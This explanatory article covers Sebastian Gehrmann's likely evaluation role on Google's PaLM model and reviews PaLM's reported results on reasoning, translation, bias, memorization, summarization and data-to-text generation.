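# Sebastian Gehrmann's contributions to Google's PaLM language model

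## What was PaLM, and what did Sebastian Gehrmann do on it?

PaLM, short for Pathways Language Model, was a large language model that Google announced in April 2022. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns in training, making it one of the largest models of its day. Google opened it to outside developers in March 2023. That May, Manyika and Dean (2023) presented PaLM 2 as the company's next-generation language model in *Google Research at I/O 2023*. Gemini came after PaLM 2.

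Sebastian Gehrmann was one of PaLM's 67 authors. He was then a researcher at Google, where he worked on evaluating the quality of machine-generated text. His authorship and general role are easier to establish than the specific parts of PaLM he worked on.

### How Google built PaLM

Google's announcement, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022), describes PaLM as a dense, decoder-only Transformer. The Transformer is the neural network design behind most modern language models. A decoder-only model processes text from left to right and extends it one piece at a time, whereas an encoder-decoder model has a separate component that processes the whole input before any writing starts. A dense model uses every parameter to process every piece of text. Some rival models of the period were sparse, using only some of their parameters at each step to save computation.

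The pieces of text are called tokens, and a token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, a paper on another large model of the same year, write out the arithmetic that all such models share. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For a text of three tokens:

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

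Training adjusts the parameters so that real text gets a higher probability. To write new text, the program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. PaLM used this same process to produce translations, computer code and answers to arithmetic problems.

Google trained the model on 6,144 of its own TPU v4 chips in two large clusters called Pods. Pathways, the system in the model's name, coordinated the work. According to *PaLM*, an unsigned summary of the research paper on the Paper Notes website, each Pod took half of every batch of training text, calculated how the parameters should change, swapped results with the other Pod and then applied the same update. Narang and Chowdhery say no one had trained a model on so many TPUs before. The earlier model Gopher had used at most 4,096 chips of an older type. They also report that training used 57.8 percent of the chips' theoretical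 capacity for arithmetic, a record for a model of this size. That figure matters because chips in a big cluster can easily spend much of their time waiting for one another.

The training text came from web pages, books, Wikipedia, conversations and computer code on GitHub. Narang and Chowdhery put the share of code at 5 percent and the share of languages other than English at 22 percent. The second figure is a little uncertain, because Maynez, Agrawal and Gehrmann (2023) reported that PaLM's training text was about 90 percent English in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Capabilities for Conditional Generation*, a later Google study that compared PaLM with other models. Both figures can be right only if the two teams counted differently, but most of the text was English by either count.

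The *PaLM* summary gives the total as 780 billion training tokens, half of them from multilingual conversations on social media. That is about 1.44 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla led researchers to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, and by that standard Google had trained a very large model on too little data.

Google also trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters. All three models used the same training text and token vocabulary, so differences in their scores probably came from size and the computation that went with it. The team could then examine which abilities improved steadily with size and which appeared only in the largest version.

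### Prompting, finetuning and text generation

The simplest way to get a model that predicts the next token to do a task is few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples into its input and leaving the model itself unchanged. For example, to get a one-sentence summary of a news story, someone might give the model the instruction "Summarize the following article:", a story, a summary of that story and then a second story. A good model then produces a summary of the second story, because that is the most likely continuation. Researchers call this one-shot prompting because the input contains a single worked example. Maynez and colleagues tested PaLM this way, with the same instruction.

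Finetuning changes a model by training it further on examples of one task. For instance, engineers could finetune a model to describe restaurants using a dataset called E2E, which has about 35,000 training examples that pair a list of facts about a restaurant with a description of it. The model learns the length and style of those descriptions along with the task. This requires a separate round of training, which takes a lot of computation for a model of 540 billion parameters.

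Natural language generation (NLG) means producing text from an input, such as a document or a table, for a stated purpose. It is called data-to-text when the input is structured data, as when a system describes a restaurant from a list of facts. Given the entries "name: Blue Heron; food: Thai; area: riverside", a system might write "The Blue Heron is a Thai restaurant by the river" or "For Thai food on the riverside, try the Blue Heron." Both are correct, but they have few words in common.

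NLG is hard to test because a task such as writing a description has many right answers, while a multiple-choice question has only one and a computer can mark it. Researchers usually compare the output with a reference text, usually written by a person, and measure how similar the two are. In the years around PaLM, Gehrmann's job was to choose the tasks, check the references and decide which measures to trust.

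### Gehrmann's work on evaluation

Gehrmann received a doctorate in computer science from Harvard in 2019, with a thesis on how people and AI systems can work together on text generation. According to his September 2024 CV, he was a senior research scientist at Google in New York from 2020 to 2022 and developed evaluation strategies for "language-producing models across many languages and tasks". He lists two parts to this work: his own benchmark project, GEM, and his work with teams building large language models, including BigScience, PaLM and PaLM 2. He worked with those teams to have the models evaluated "in a responsible and consistent way". In 2022 he left for Bloomberg, where he first ran language technology and later responsible AI, the post he held when he gave the talk *Mitigating AI Content Risks in Finance* (2025).

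GEM, which stands for Generation, Evaluation, and Metrics, is a shared set of NLG tasks on which researchers can compare their systems. Gehrmann, Adewumi and colleagues started it (*The GEM Benchmark*, 2021) because new systems were being tested on different datasets, most of them English, and reported with scores known to be flawed. They called it a "living" benchmark because the organizers would replace tasks that systems had mastered and add better measures as they became available. Members of the group proposed 35 datasets, and after a survey about what they wanted from the collection and a vote, eleven were included in the first version. The tasks included writing restaurant descriptions in English and Czech, writing sentences about highlighted cells in a table, and summarizing news articles.

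By June 2022, two months after Google announced PaLM, the project had quickly grown to 40 datasets in 51 languages (Gehrmann, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022, *GEMv2*). Data-to-text was the most common type of task, followed by summarization. Every dataset had a "data card" documenting who made it, how to use it and what its risks were, and shared software loaded the data and calculated the scores. Gehrmann writes in his CV that he led more than 100 researchers in this work. It was close to ideal preparation for testing a model like PaLM. The first version of GEM came out the year before the PaLM announcement, so Gehrmann already had a tested set of writing tasks and knew their weak points.

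BigScience was an open collaboration to build a large language model and release it to the public. The company Hugging Face and language researchers in France started it. Le Scao and colleagues report that more than 1,200 people registered and that the project had 30 working groups. It produced BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters trained on 46 human languages.

Gehrmann describes himself as "evaluation chair" for BigScience, though its list of working groups names seven evaluation chairs, including him. He was also the only chair of a subgroup on "intrinsic evaluation", which was to examine what a model has learned about grammar, meaning and the world. Thomas Scialom and Verena Rieser chaired the subgroup that covered tests on practical tasks such as summarization, and Aurélie Névéol chaired the one on bias and social impact. A chair's main duty was to coordinate, but chairs also had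 to do the minimum themselves if nobody else turned up. Le Scao and colleagues also list Gehrmann among the contributors to BLOOM's evaluation and interpretability work.

### His part in PaLM

*PaLM*, the journal version of the paper (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2023), lists Gehrmann tenth among its 67 authors. The order is not alphabetical, and the five people whom Narang and Chowdhery thank as advisers come last, so position seems to carry some meaning. Tenth place may reflect a substantial share of the work, but it is not reliable evidence of one. In the announcement, Narang and Chowdhery also thank Gehrmann in a long list of colleagues, without saying what any of them did.

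The evidence that Gehrmann worked on evaluation is good too, although much of it comes from him. Besides the CV, it includes his speaker's biography for a 2022 talk at Stanford, *The state of evaluation in NLP*, which describes his work at Google as "the evaluation of language models". In the talk, he complained that the field was judging new models by old methods. A profile by the podcast publisher TWIML AI, *Sebastian Gehrmann*, is less precise. It credits him with work on the "development" of BLOOM, PaLM and PaLM 2 while he was at Google, which could suggest that he helped to design or train them. But BLOOM was not a Google model, and the CV is more specific and closer to the source, so "evaluation" is the safer word.

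There is a fairly strong circumstantial case that Gehrmann ran the tests of PaLM's writing. Maynez and colleagues describe PaLM as the first model of its kind to get a broad evaluation of natural language generation (NLG), with summarization and data-to-text tasks in several languages. OpenAI had tested GPT-3's text generation only on translation. Google had tested GLaM on nothing longer than short answers to questions, and LaMDA on no NLG tasks at all. Someone on the PaLM team therefore added a kind of test that earlier teams had left out, and it was the kind that GEM specialized in. Only two of PaLM's 67 authors, Gehrmann and Joshua Maynez, are also credited on GEMv2.

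The same two then wrote the 2023 study with Priyanka Agrawal, who was not an author of the PaLM paper. They again tested PaLM on summarization and data-to-text tasks, this time alongside competing models. They took every dataset from GEM and used simple prompts like those in the original PaLM tests. Gehrmann has a Google address on the study, although he had moved to Bloomberg in 2022. The work probably began while he was at Google, not long after PaLM, and seems to continue what the two had already started.

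Gehrmann could also have contributed to one or more other parts of the project. He had published on gender bias in language models in 2020, and the PaLM team tested for bias. The team also released a datasheet describing the training data, and documenting datasets was half of what GEM did. His BigScience role had little to do with summarization.

The unsigned *PaLM* summary repeats part of the division of labor in the paper's appendix. It credits Katherine Lee, Daphne Ippolito and Jacob Devlin with the work on memorization, meaning the model's reproduction of passages from its training text, and Marie Pellat, Kevin Robinson, Sunipa Dev, Parker Barnes "and others" with the analysis of risks. Gehrmann is not among the two dozen or so people it mentions, but neither is Maynez, and it leaves out whoever ran the NLG tests. His absence is therefore weak evidence about his role. The announcement,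 the CV and the two biographies do not connect him with the risk analysis either, or with any specific result. The summarization and data-to-text tests remain the most likely place for his work on PaLM.

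## What did Google report about PaLM's abilities and risks?

In 2022, Google mainly publicized PaLM's results in answering questions, solving arithmetic problems, repairing code and translating, which had little to do with summarization or data-to-text generation. These results came from the whole PaLM team, not Gehrmann in particular.

The widest comparison used 29 English tasks, such as answering trivia questions, filling in missing words and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Narang and Chowdhery report that PaLM beat earlier large models, including GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla, on 28 of the 29 tasks when the models were given only a few worked examples. PaLM was therefore probably the best general model of its day at these tasks, though a smaller model finetuned on one of them might still have beaten it. Some lead was unsurprising, since PaLM had about three times as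 many parameters as GPT-3.

The team also tested PaLM on BIG-bench, a large collection of unusual tasks from hundreds of researchers. On 58 of these tasks, PaLM, given five worked examples, scored higher than the average person who tried them. These tasks included telling cause from effect and guessing a film from a row of emoji.

That average covers very uneven results. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which even the largest PaLM model did no better than chance. Many of them involve abstract reasoning, such as chess or hard mathematics. Researchers later put 23 difficult tasks into a separate test, BIG-Bench Hard. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), PaLM and GPT-3 scored below the average human rater on this test when they had to answer directly. This was partly by design, because the test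 left out any task on which a model had already beaten people. According to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4, which OpenAI released a year after PaLM, matched or beat people on 17 of the 23 tasks. The models of 2026 are far stronger than PaLM or GPT-4.

The team finetuned PaLM on Python code and named the result PaLM-Coder. They tested it on DeepFix, a set of broken C programs. PaLM-Coder got 82.1 percent of them to compile, meaning that a computer could translate them into a form it can run, compared with the previous best of 71.7 percent. A program that compiles can still do the wrong thing, so the score is not evidence that the repaired programs worked as intended.

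### Chain-of-thought prompting

PaLM's mathematics result depended on a new way of writing prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added intermediate steps to each worked example, which had previously included only the question and the answer. The model then writes out its own steps before it answers.

One problem used to illustrate chain-of-thought prompting is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt first gives an example about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. In an ordinary prompt, the example ends with just the answer, 11, and the model wrongly answers 27 for the cafeteria. In a chain-of-thought prompt, the example also shows that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then calculates that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.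 Each step becomes part of the text that the model is continuing, so it can do one small sum at a time.

The main test was GSM8K, a collection of thousands of school mathematics problems. Wei, Wang and colleagues found that the method made almost no difference to the smallest PaLM model and a huge difference to the largest:

| PaLM's parameters | Solved with ordinary prompts | Solved with chain-of-thought prompts |
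|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

When the researchers used a calculator to redo the model's sums, the top score rose to 58.6 percent. Narang and Chowdhery report a score of 58 percent with eight worked examples in the prompt, compared with an earlier best of 55 percent. Their 58 percent probably includes the calculator, and without it PaLM's lead was only about two points. The earlier record came from a GPT-3 model that also had a calculator, a second program to check its answers, and finetuning on 7,500 problems. Beating that record with eight examples was more impressive than the three-point margin suggests. Narang and Chowdhery add that children aged 9 to 12, for whom the problems were written, solve 60 percent on average.

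Wei, Wang and colleagues also tried to find out why the method worked. To test whether the extra text helped only by giving the model more computation before it answered, they had it write a row of dots in place of the steps. That did no better than an ordinary prompt, and neither did putting the reasoning after the answer. Writing only an equation helped little on GSM8K. The model seems to have used the reasoning steps written in words.

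The smaller models did worse because they often misread the problem. In one problem, Tracy cuts 4 feet of wire into 6-inch pieces, and the model has to work out how many she gets. The 62-billion-parameter model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the largest model converted the wire to 48 inches and correctly answered 8. GSM8K gives credit only for the final number, so a high score does not prove that the reasoning was sound. Wei, Wang and colleagues read 50 correct answers from LaMDA, another Google model, and found good reasoning in nearly all of them. They warn that correct answers are less likely to come from good reasoning on multiple-choice tests, where a model can easily pick the right option for a bad reason.

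### Did some abilities appear suddenly?

Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability "emergent" if large models have it but small ones don't. Nobody could predict such an ability just by extending the trend from smaller models. A larger model might therefore acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gets about half the answers right. Given one worked example, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that its left-to-right design was the cause. PaLM had the same basic design, but its 540-billion-parameter version scored clearly above chance and much higher than its 62-billion-parameter version.

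Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the method of scoring can create such jumps. Suppose that an answer has five steps and earns a point only if all five are right. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, then

probability of a fully correct answer = p⁵

If a problem has five steps and the model independently gets each one right with probability p, the whole answer is right about 3 percent of the time when p is 0.5, 17 percent when it is 0.7, and 59 percent when it is 0.9. The model has improved steadily, but on a graph its score seems to jump suddenly from near zero. If the researchers count wrong steps instead, the average falls in a straight line, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Small tests make the jump look even more sudden. On a test of 20 questions, a model with a true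 success rate of 3 percent would score zero about half the time and appear to have no ability at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models of several sizes, using multiplication and addition problems. The jumps disappeared when they gave partial credit, and with more test questions even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92 percent of the sudden abilities other researchers had reported on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving either full or no credit for a multiple-choice answer.

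Wei, Tay and colleagues had already considered part of this argument. They agreed that all-or-nothing scores can hide gradual progress, but pointed out that jumps also occur on tasks with a single short answer, such as Word in Context, where there are no per-step probabilities to multiply. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that a model goes from no credit to full credit when the probability it gives the right option rises from 49 to 51 percent. When they scored LaMDA on its probabilities, its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared.

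They could not do the same for PaLM, because Google had not given them access to the model or its outputs. PaLM's jump on Word in Context may therefore be real, and they do not claim that sudden abilities are impossible. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the paper had not fully refuted the idea. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that better scoring smooths out some jumps but not others.

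I think the reply is strongest for arithmetic, where an answer really is a string of digits that must all be right.

Even there, the jump matters to anyone who needs the complete answer, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Narang and Chowdhery found that PaLM's average score across the 58 BIG-bench tasks rose steadily each time its size multiplied, with no sudden jump.

### Translation

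Google also reported strong translation results, even though most of PaLM's training text was in English. *Prompting PaLM for Translation* (Vilar, Freitag and colleagues, 2022) explains that PaLM rivaled specialized translation systems in some of the original tests, particularly those into English. But those tests used old collections of sentences and the BLEU score, which counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with a reference translation. BLEU is a poor guide to quality when the translations are already good.

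Vilar and colleagues, who also worked at Google, tested PaLM again on news articles from 2021. They used BLEURT, a score from a trained model that estimates how close an output is in meaning to a reference, and hired professional translators to mark the errors. A major error cost 5 points and most minor ones cost 1, so lower scores are better:

| Translation | Best 2021 competition system | Google Translate | PaLM |
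|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 1.18 | 1.59 | 1.58 |
| German to English | 1.31 | 1.71 | 1.92 |
| English to Chinese | 2.47 | 3.23 | 3.24 |
| Chinese to English | 3.11 | 3.12 | 3.60 |

PaLM was about as good as Google Translate when translating from English and worse when translating into English. It was worse than the best specialized system in every comparison. Its translations were about as fluent as that system's, but they left out more of the original. In German-to-English translation, translators found 51 major omissions in PaLM's work and 19 in the best system's.

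The old tests also overlapped with PaLM's training text. In the 2014 French-to-English set, about 31 percent of the English reference sentences did, compared with about 2 percent or less in the 2021 sets. PaLM could have done well on some of the old sentences because the answers were in its training text. But Vilar and colleagues gave PaLM one sentence at a time, without the rest of the article, which may have made it look worse than it was. They tested only languages that were fairly common in its training text.

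They assumed that this text contained no substantial amount of translation. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, found that it did. They used software to pick out passages that mixed English with another language, then looked for pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning. They found more than 30 million translation pairs, covering all 44 languages they checked, although only 0.34 percent of the passages in the training data contained such a pair.

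To test the pairs' effect, Briakou and colleagues trained small models with and without them. For translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no worked examples, removing the pairs cut a one-billion-parameter model's BLEU score from 12.5 to 5.1. An eight-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. PaLM did see translations during training, but it is unclear how much the full 540-billion-parameter model depended on the pairs, because the researchers did not train a model of that size without them.

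Briakou and colleagues also found that PaLM wrote in the correct language 97 percent of the time, up from 69 percent, when they labeled the target language in the prompt with its native name, such as "Français" instead of "French". As a result, its translations out of English improved a lot. The difference disappeared when the prompt included five worked examples.

### Bias, toxicity and memorization

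Google published a datasheet about PaLM's training data, a model card about its intended uses and testing, and analyses of bias in both the data and the model's output. In the announcement, Narang and Chowdhery warned that these gave only an outline of the risks, and that developers would have to test for harm in each use. For instance, a model that scores well on a general bias test could still give some patients worse medical advice than others. The announcement contains no figures for bias, toxicity or memorization, though later papers give some idea of the results and how far to trust such tests.

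The WinoGender bias test checks whether stereotypes about jobs affect how a model interprets a sentence. In "The electrician told the customer that she had finished the wiring," the word "she" means the electrician, but a model that associates electricians with men may choose the customer. Wei, Tay and colleagues cite PaLM as evidence that larger models do better on this test. The improvement could come from better reading in general, and the test covers only gender and occupation. They also mention a different test on which larger models showed more bias when the question was ambiguous.

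The prompt can also affect bias scores. *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* (2022) describes tests of Google's Flan models, which are separate from PaLM. Chain-of-thought prompting generally made all but the smallest of these models less likely to choose the unbiased answer. The same method greatly improved PaLM's results in mathematics and might also have made its bias worse, but these tests can't show whether it did.

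Toxicity means rude or abusive language. A common test, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), gives a model the beginning of a sentence from the web to complete. A program called Perspective API then estimates the probability that the result is toxic. Researchers often collect 25 continuations of each prompt and record the worst, because a model that usually produces inoffensive text may still occasionally produce something offensive. Wei, Tay and colleagues cite research on other models showing that larger ones could produce more toxic replies, but that including examples of helpful and harmless behavior in the prompt reduced the problem.

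The toxicity scores depend heavily on Perspective API, which the test's creators describe as imperfect and biased. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) points out that the API also changes over time. The same text can get a different score a year later, so comparing a 2022 toxicity score for PaLM with a newer model's is risky unless someone rescores both sets of outputs.

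Language models can memorize training text and repeat it, which can expose private information or reproduce copyrighted work. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that memorization increases with the size of the model, how often a passage appears in the training data and the length of the prompt. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) found in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that a larger PaLM model reproduced well-known texts more than a smaller one did. They also found that counts of exact copies miss near copies.

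Google later compared PaLM with Gemma, a family of small models it released in 2024. *Gemma* (2024) reports similarly low rates of memorization for Gemma and for PaLM models of about the same size. The 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM may memorize more, since larger models tend to. Gemma at first seemed to memorize much less than PaLM, but only because the test passages came from text that was mostly missing from Gemma's training data.

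The measured amount of copying also depends on whether near copies are counted. Counting them raised Gemma's total by about half, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found them roughly 24 times as common as exact copies in its newer models. A low rate of exact copying is therefore weak evidence that a model rarely repeats its training text. The rate also treats a private phone number the same as a line from a famous speech, although only the phone number threatens anyone's privacy.

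## How well did PaLM summarize documents and turn data into text?

With one worked example in its prompt, PaLM could describe simple data almost as well as models finetuned for the job. It was weaker at writing summaries, and much weaker at writing them in languages such as Telugu. Finetuning raised its scores on every task.

These results come from Maynez and colleagues, who extended the original PaLM tests in 2023. Earlier teams had hardly tested their models' writing, so the researchers ran several rival models themselves.

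### The tests

The study covers eight models, counting the 8-billion and 540-billion-parameter versions of PaLM separately. Like PaLM, LaMDA and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 are large decoder-only models. T5 and mT5 are encoder-decoder models with 11 billion parameters each. T5's training text was more than 99 percent English, while mT5's covered 101 languages. LongT5 is a smaller variant of T5 that can take longer inputs, and ST-MoE is a large sparse model.

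Each model faced 27 tasks, all from GEM. The paper gives the number of languages as 14, though its tables list 16. Five of the tasks were data-to-text:

- E2E asks for a description of a restaurant from a list of facts.
- WebNLG, in English and Russian, asks for sentences that express three-part facts, such as "The Velvet Underground, genre, proto-punk", an example from *OpeNLGauge* (2025), a paper on scoring generated text.
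- ToTTo asks for one sentence about the highlighted cells of a table. Gehrmann was an author of the 2020 paper that introduced it.
- Czech Restaurant asks for a one-sentence reply in a conversation about restaurants.

The other 22 were summarization tasks. In XSum, the model reads a news article and has to produce its opening sentence. In XL-Sum, it has to write a one-sentence summary in the article's own language, and in MLSum, a summary of several sentences in Spanish or German. In WikiLingua, it has to produce the section headings of how-to guides, sometimes in English when the guide is in another language.

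For the one-shot tests, the researchers chose the worked example at random and used a minimal instruction, which for data was "Verbalize:". They did not tune the prompts or use chain-of-thought prompting, because a prompt developed on one model can give that model an unfair advantage. Gehrmann knew what such prompting could do, having co-authored the 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting and BIG-Bench Hard. Because the prompts were not tuned, the one-shot scores are closer to what an ordinary user would have got from PaLM than to the best it could do. Maynez and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts or examples might have changed the results a lot.

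They also finetuned both versions of PaLM on each task and compared them with finetuned T5, mT5, LongT5 and ST-MoE. The T5 models used beam search, which tracks several candidate texts and returns the most probable one. The researchers had trouble running beam search on the largest models, so PaLM instead picked each token at random from the ten most likely, which may have lowered its scores slightly.

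Long articles were a problem for most of the models. The researchers cut inputs to 2,048 tokens, but the average MLSum article has about 4,150, so a model often received only about half of the article. LongT5 did slightly better than T5 on MLSum despite having about a quarter as many parameters.

### How ROUGE-L works

The main score in the study is ROUGE-L. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, based it on the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference have in common. The words must come in the same order in both texts, but other words may come between them. If that sequence has L words, the reference has m words and the output has n, then

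recall = L / m

precision = L / n

F-score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2L / (m + n)

Recall is the share of the reference that the output reproduces, and precision is the share of the output that matches the reference. The F-score combines them and is low if either is low. Researchers usually multiply it by 100.

In one of Lin's examples, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The output "police kill the gunman" shares three words with the reference in the same order and scores 0.75. The output "the gunman kill police" has only "the gunman" in the right order and scores 0.5, which is high for a sentence with the opposite meaning.

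Length affects the score too. Suppose the reference is the five-word headline "Floods close coastal rail line" and a model writes "Floods close coastal rail line after two days of heavy rain, and buses replace trains." The output has 15 words and contains the whole reference, so recall is 5/5 = 1. Precision is 5/15 = 1/3, and the F-score is 2 × 5 / (5 + 15) = 0.5. The ten extra words halve the score, even if they are all true and useful.

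This matters for PaLM because prompted models wrote too much. Maynez and colleagues found that prompted models' outputs were on average two to three times as long as the references, while finetuned models' outputs were about 80 percent as long. A finetuned model learns from thousands of examples how long an answer should be, but a prompted model has only one to go by. Decoder-only models also don't always learn to produce a token that marks the end of a text. The researchers relied on the models to copy the blank line that separated the examples in the prompt, but sometimes a model left it out and kept writing until it reached the length limit. The researchers trimmed the longest outputs, but the averages stayed high.

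The formula gives the highest score an output of a given length can get. An output twice as long as its reference can score at most 67, one three times as long at most 50, and one 80 percent as long at most 89. Prompted models therefore started at a disadvantage unrelated to whether they understood the article.

In practice the penalty is probably smaller than these limits suggest. Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, had four systems write news summaries of different lengths and scored them with ROUGE-1, a related measure that counts single shared words in any order. Scores rose steeply with length at first and declined only gradually once summaries passed about 100 words. The references in that test average about 55 words, according to *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), so a summary could be well over its reference's length before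 its score began to fall. Most of PaLM's outputs, at two to three times the length of their references, were probably past that point, but not by enough to lose half their credit.

Sun and colleagues suggest dividing a system's score by that of a program that picks sentences at random until it reaches the same length. This can reverse a result. One system scored 0.363 with a limit of 70 words and 0.345 with a limit of 50, but the shorter summaries beat random selection by 33 percent and the longer ones by 26 percent. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* recommends reporting length separately, after finding two systems with almost the same ROUGE-1 score even though one wrote about 40 percent more. Maynez and colleagues advise against comparing prompted models on word overlap without adjusting for length, but did not adjust their own main scores this way.

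### PaLM's scores

The table gives ROUGE-L scores for the 540-billion-parameter PaLM and two other models on four of the tasks. The Telugu scores are based on pieces of words instead of whole words, so they cannot be compared with the English ones.

| Task | PaLM, one-shot | GPT-3.5, one-shot | PaLM, finetuned | mT5, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E (restaurant descriptions) | 46.6 | 46.6 | 52.3 | 52.2 |
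| ToTTo (sentences about tables) | 50.7 | 51.9 | 67.5 | 65.5 |
| XSum (English news) | 28.6 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 33.2 |
| XL-Sum (Telugu news) | 7.7 | 13.1 | 30.0 | 33.5 |

With one example in its prompt, PaLM reached 89 percent of its finetuned score on E2E, but only 26 percent when summarizing Telugu news. Maynez and colleagues conclude that the gap between prompting and finetuning is much smaller for data-to-text than for summarization. That is true of E2E and WebNLG, but the gap on ToTTo is 17 points, twice as large as on XSum.

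Some of the XSum gap could be due to length alone. The study doesn't give PaLM's output lengths for each task, but if they were typical, at 2.5 times the reference length when prompted and 0.8 times when finetuned, the two scores would mean that the prompted summaries contained about half of the reference's words in order and the finetuned ones about a third. This comparison favors the prompted model, since a longer text includes more common words by chance. Still, the higher finetuned score doesn't prove that finetuning made PaLM better at finding an article's main point.

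Wording and length probably don't explain the whole gap between PaLM's results with and without finetuning, because the gap also appears in BLEURT scores, which are based on meaning. Finetuning raised PaLM's BLEURT score from 46.9 to 55.5 on XSum and from 35.0 to 49.1 on Telugu news.

After finetuning, the 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM had a higher ROUGE-L score than the prompted 540-billion-parameter model on all 27 tasks. A company that needed only restaurant descriptions in a fixed style would have been better off finetuning the small model, which is also far cheaper to run. On E2E, the finetuned small model scored slightly higher than the finetuned large one, 52.9 to 52.3. Maynez and colleagues suspect that finetuned models have reached the limit of what the scores can measure on such tasks. Size still helped with summaries, where the finetuned large model beat the small one by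 5 points on XSum and nearly 10 on Telugu news.

Among the prompted models, PaLM beat LaMDA on every task, usually by a wide margin. GPT-3.5 had about a third as many parameters as PaLM, but its ROUGE-L score was higher on 17 tasks, lower on nine and equal on one. In Telugu, Bengali, Thai and Hindi, however, PaLM was ahead on BLEURT even though GPT-3.5 was ahead on ROUGE-L. Maynez and colleagues report that the different scores mostly agree, but they checked this only for finetuned models, so their check doesn't show which of the two prompted models was better.

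The training data for any of the models might also have included some of the test material. Maynez and colleagues say this is hard to rule out, especially for models whose developers reveal little about their data. XSum is particularly exposed because each reference summary is the first sentence of the original article, so training data that included the original web article would also have included the summary.

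By 2026, finetuning had lost most of its advantage on at least one data-to-text test. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) used an older version of WebNLG and put three worked examples in each prompt. GPT-5 mini scored 70.2 on ROUGE-L and Nemotron-3-Ultra scored 72.3, compared with 70.5 for a smaller finetuned model.

### Reading and writing other languages

PaLM did best when writing in English, even if the source was in another language. After finetuning, it had the top ROUGE-L score for summarizing Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese how-to guides in English. But when the summary was in a language other than English, mT5, which has about a fiftieth of PaLM's parameters, had or shared the best score on 10 of 15 tasks. Maynez and colleagues conclude that models trained mostly on English are better at processing other languages than at writing them.

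A comparison of T5 and mT5 suggests that the training text was responsible. The two models have the same number of parameters and a similar design. T5 scored 43.1 on English XL-Sum articles and 2.3 on Hindi ones, while mT5 scored 41.8 and 43.5. PaLM fell between the two. Most of its training text was English, but it had far more text in other languages than T5 had.

PaLM's own results only partly support the researchers' explanation that its main weakness was writing in languages other than English. That weakness should have put it behind mT5 when it summarized Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese news in the original language, but the two models scored within half a point of each other in all three. PaLM did lose the lead of two to four points that it had when writing in English, which fits the explanation, but the English summaries were of how-to guides, a different kind of text from news. Its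 largest deficits were in Korean, Bengali and Thai, so the language seems to have mattered as much as whether PaLM had to write in it.

One of PaLM's three wins is also doubtful. Its finetuned Vietnamese-to-English summaries have the best ROUGE-L score, 32.9, but score only 0.4 on ROUGE-2, which counts the pairs of neighboring words a summary shares with its reference. mT5 scored 14.8 on ROUGE-2. Summaries that share so many words in order with their references should also share more neighboring pairs, so one of PaLM's two scores is probably a mistake.

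Later models had similar trouble with less common languages. Palen-Michel and Lignos (2025), in *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages*, found that a finetuned mT5 model beat prompted models of up to 70 billion parameters on most measures. In Khmer, it had a ROUGE-L score of 31.3, and the best of the larger prompted models had 15.0. Some models wrote in the wrong language, including Mixtral, whose output for Khmer articles was about three quarters English. Maynez and colleagues do not report how often PaLM did this, but it had sometimes translated into the wrong language when its prompt contained no examples, and the same error would help to explain its very low one-shot scores. In June 2026, *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* reported that models still summarized less well into 24 other languages than from English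 into English.

### Advice for testing later models

Maynez and colleagues advise teams that need to check a model repeatedly during training to use the same simple prompts for every model, choose the worked examples at random and watch for unusually long outputs. If the ranking of finetuned models on a task keeps changing, the task may be too easy to separate them, although it can still be useful for comparing prompted models. They call human evaluation "vital" for comparing prompted models with finetuned ones. Their study makes that comparison throughout without human judges, so its most prominent result is provisional by their own standard.

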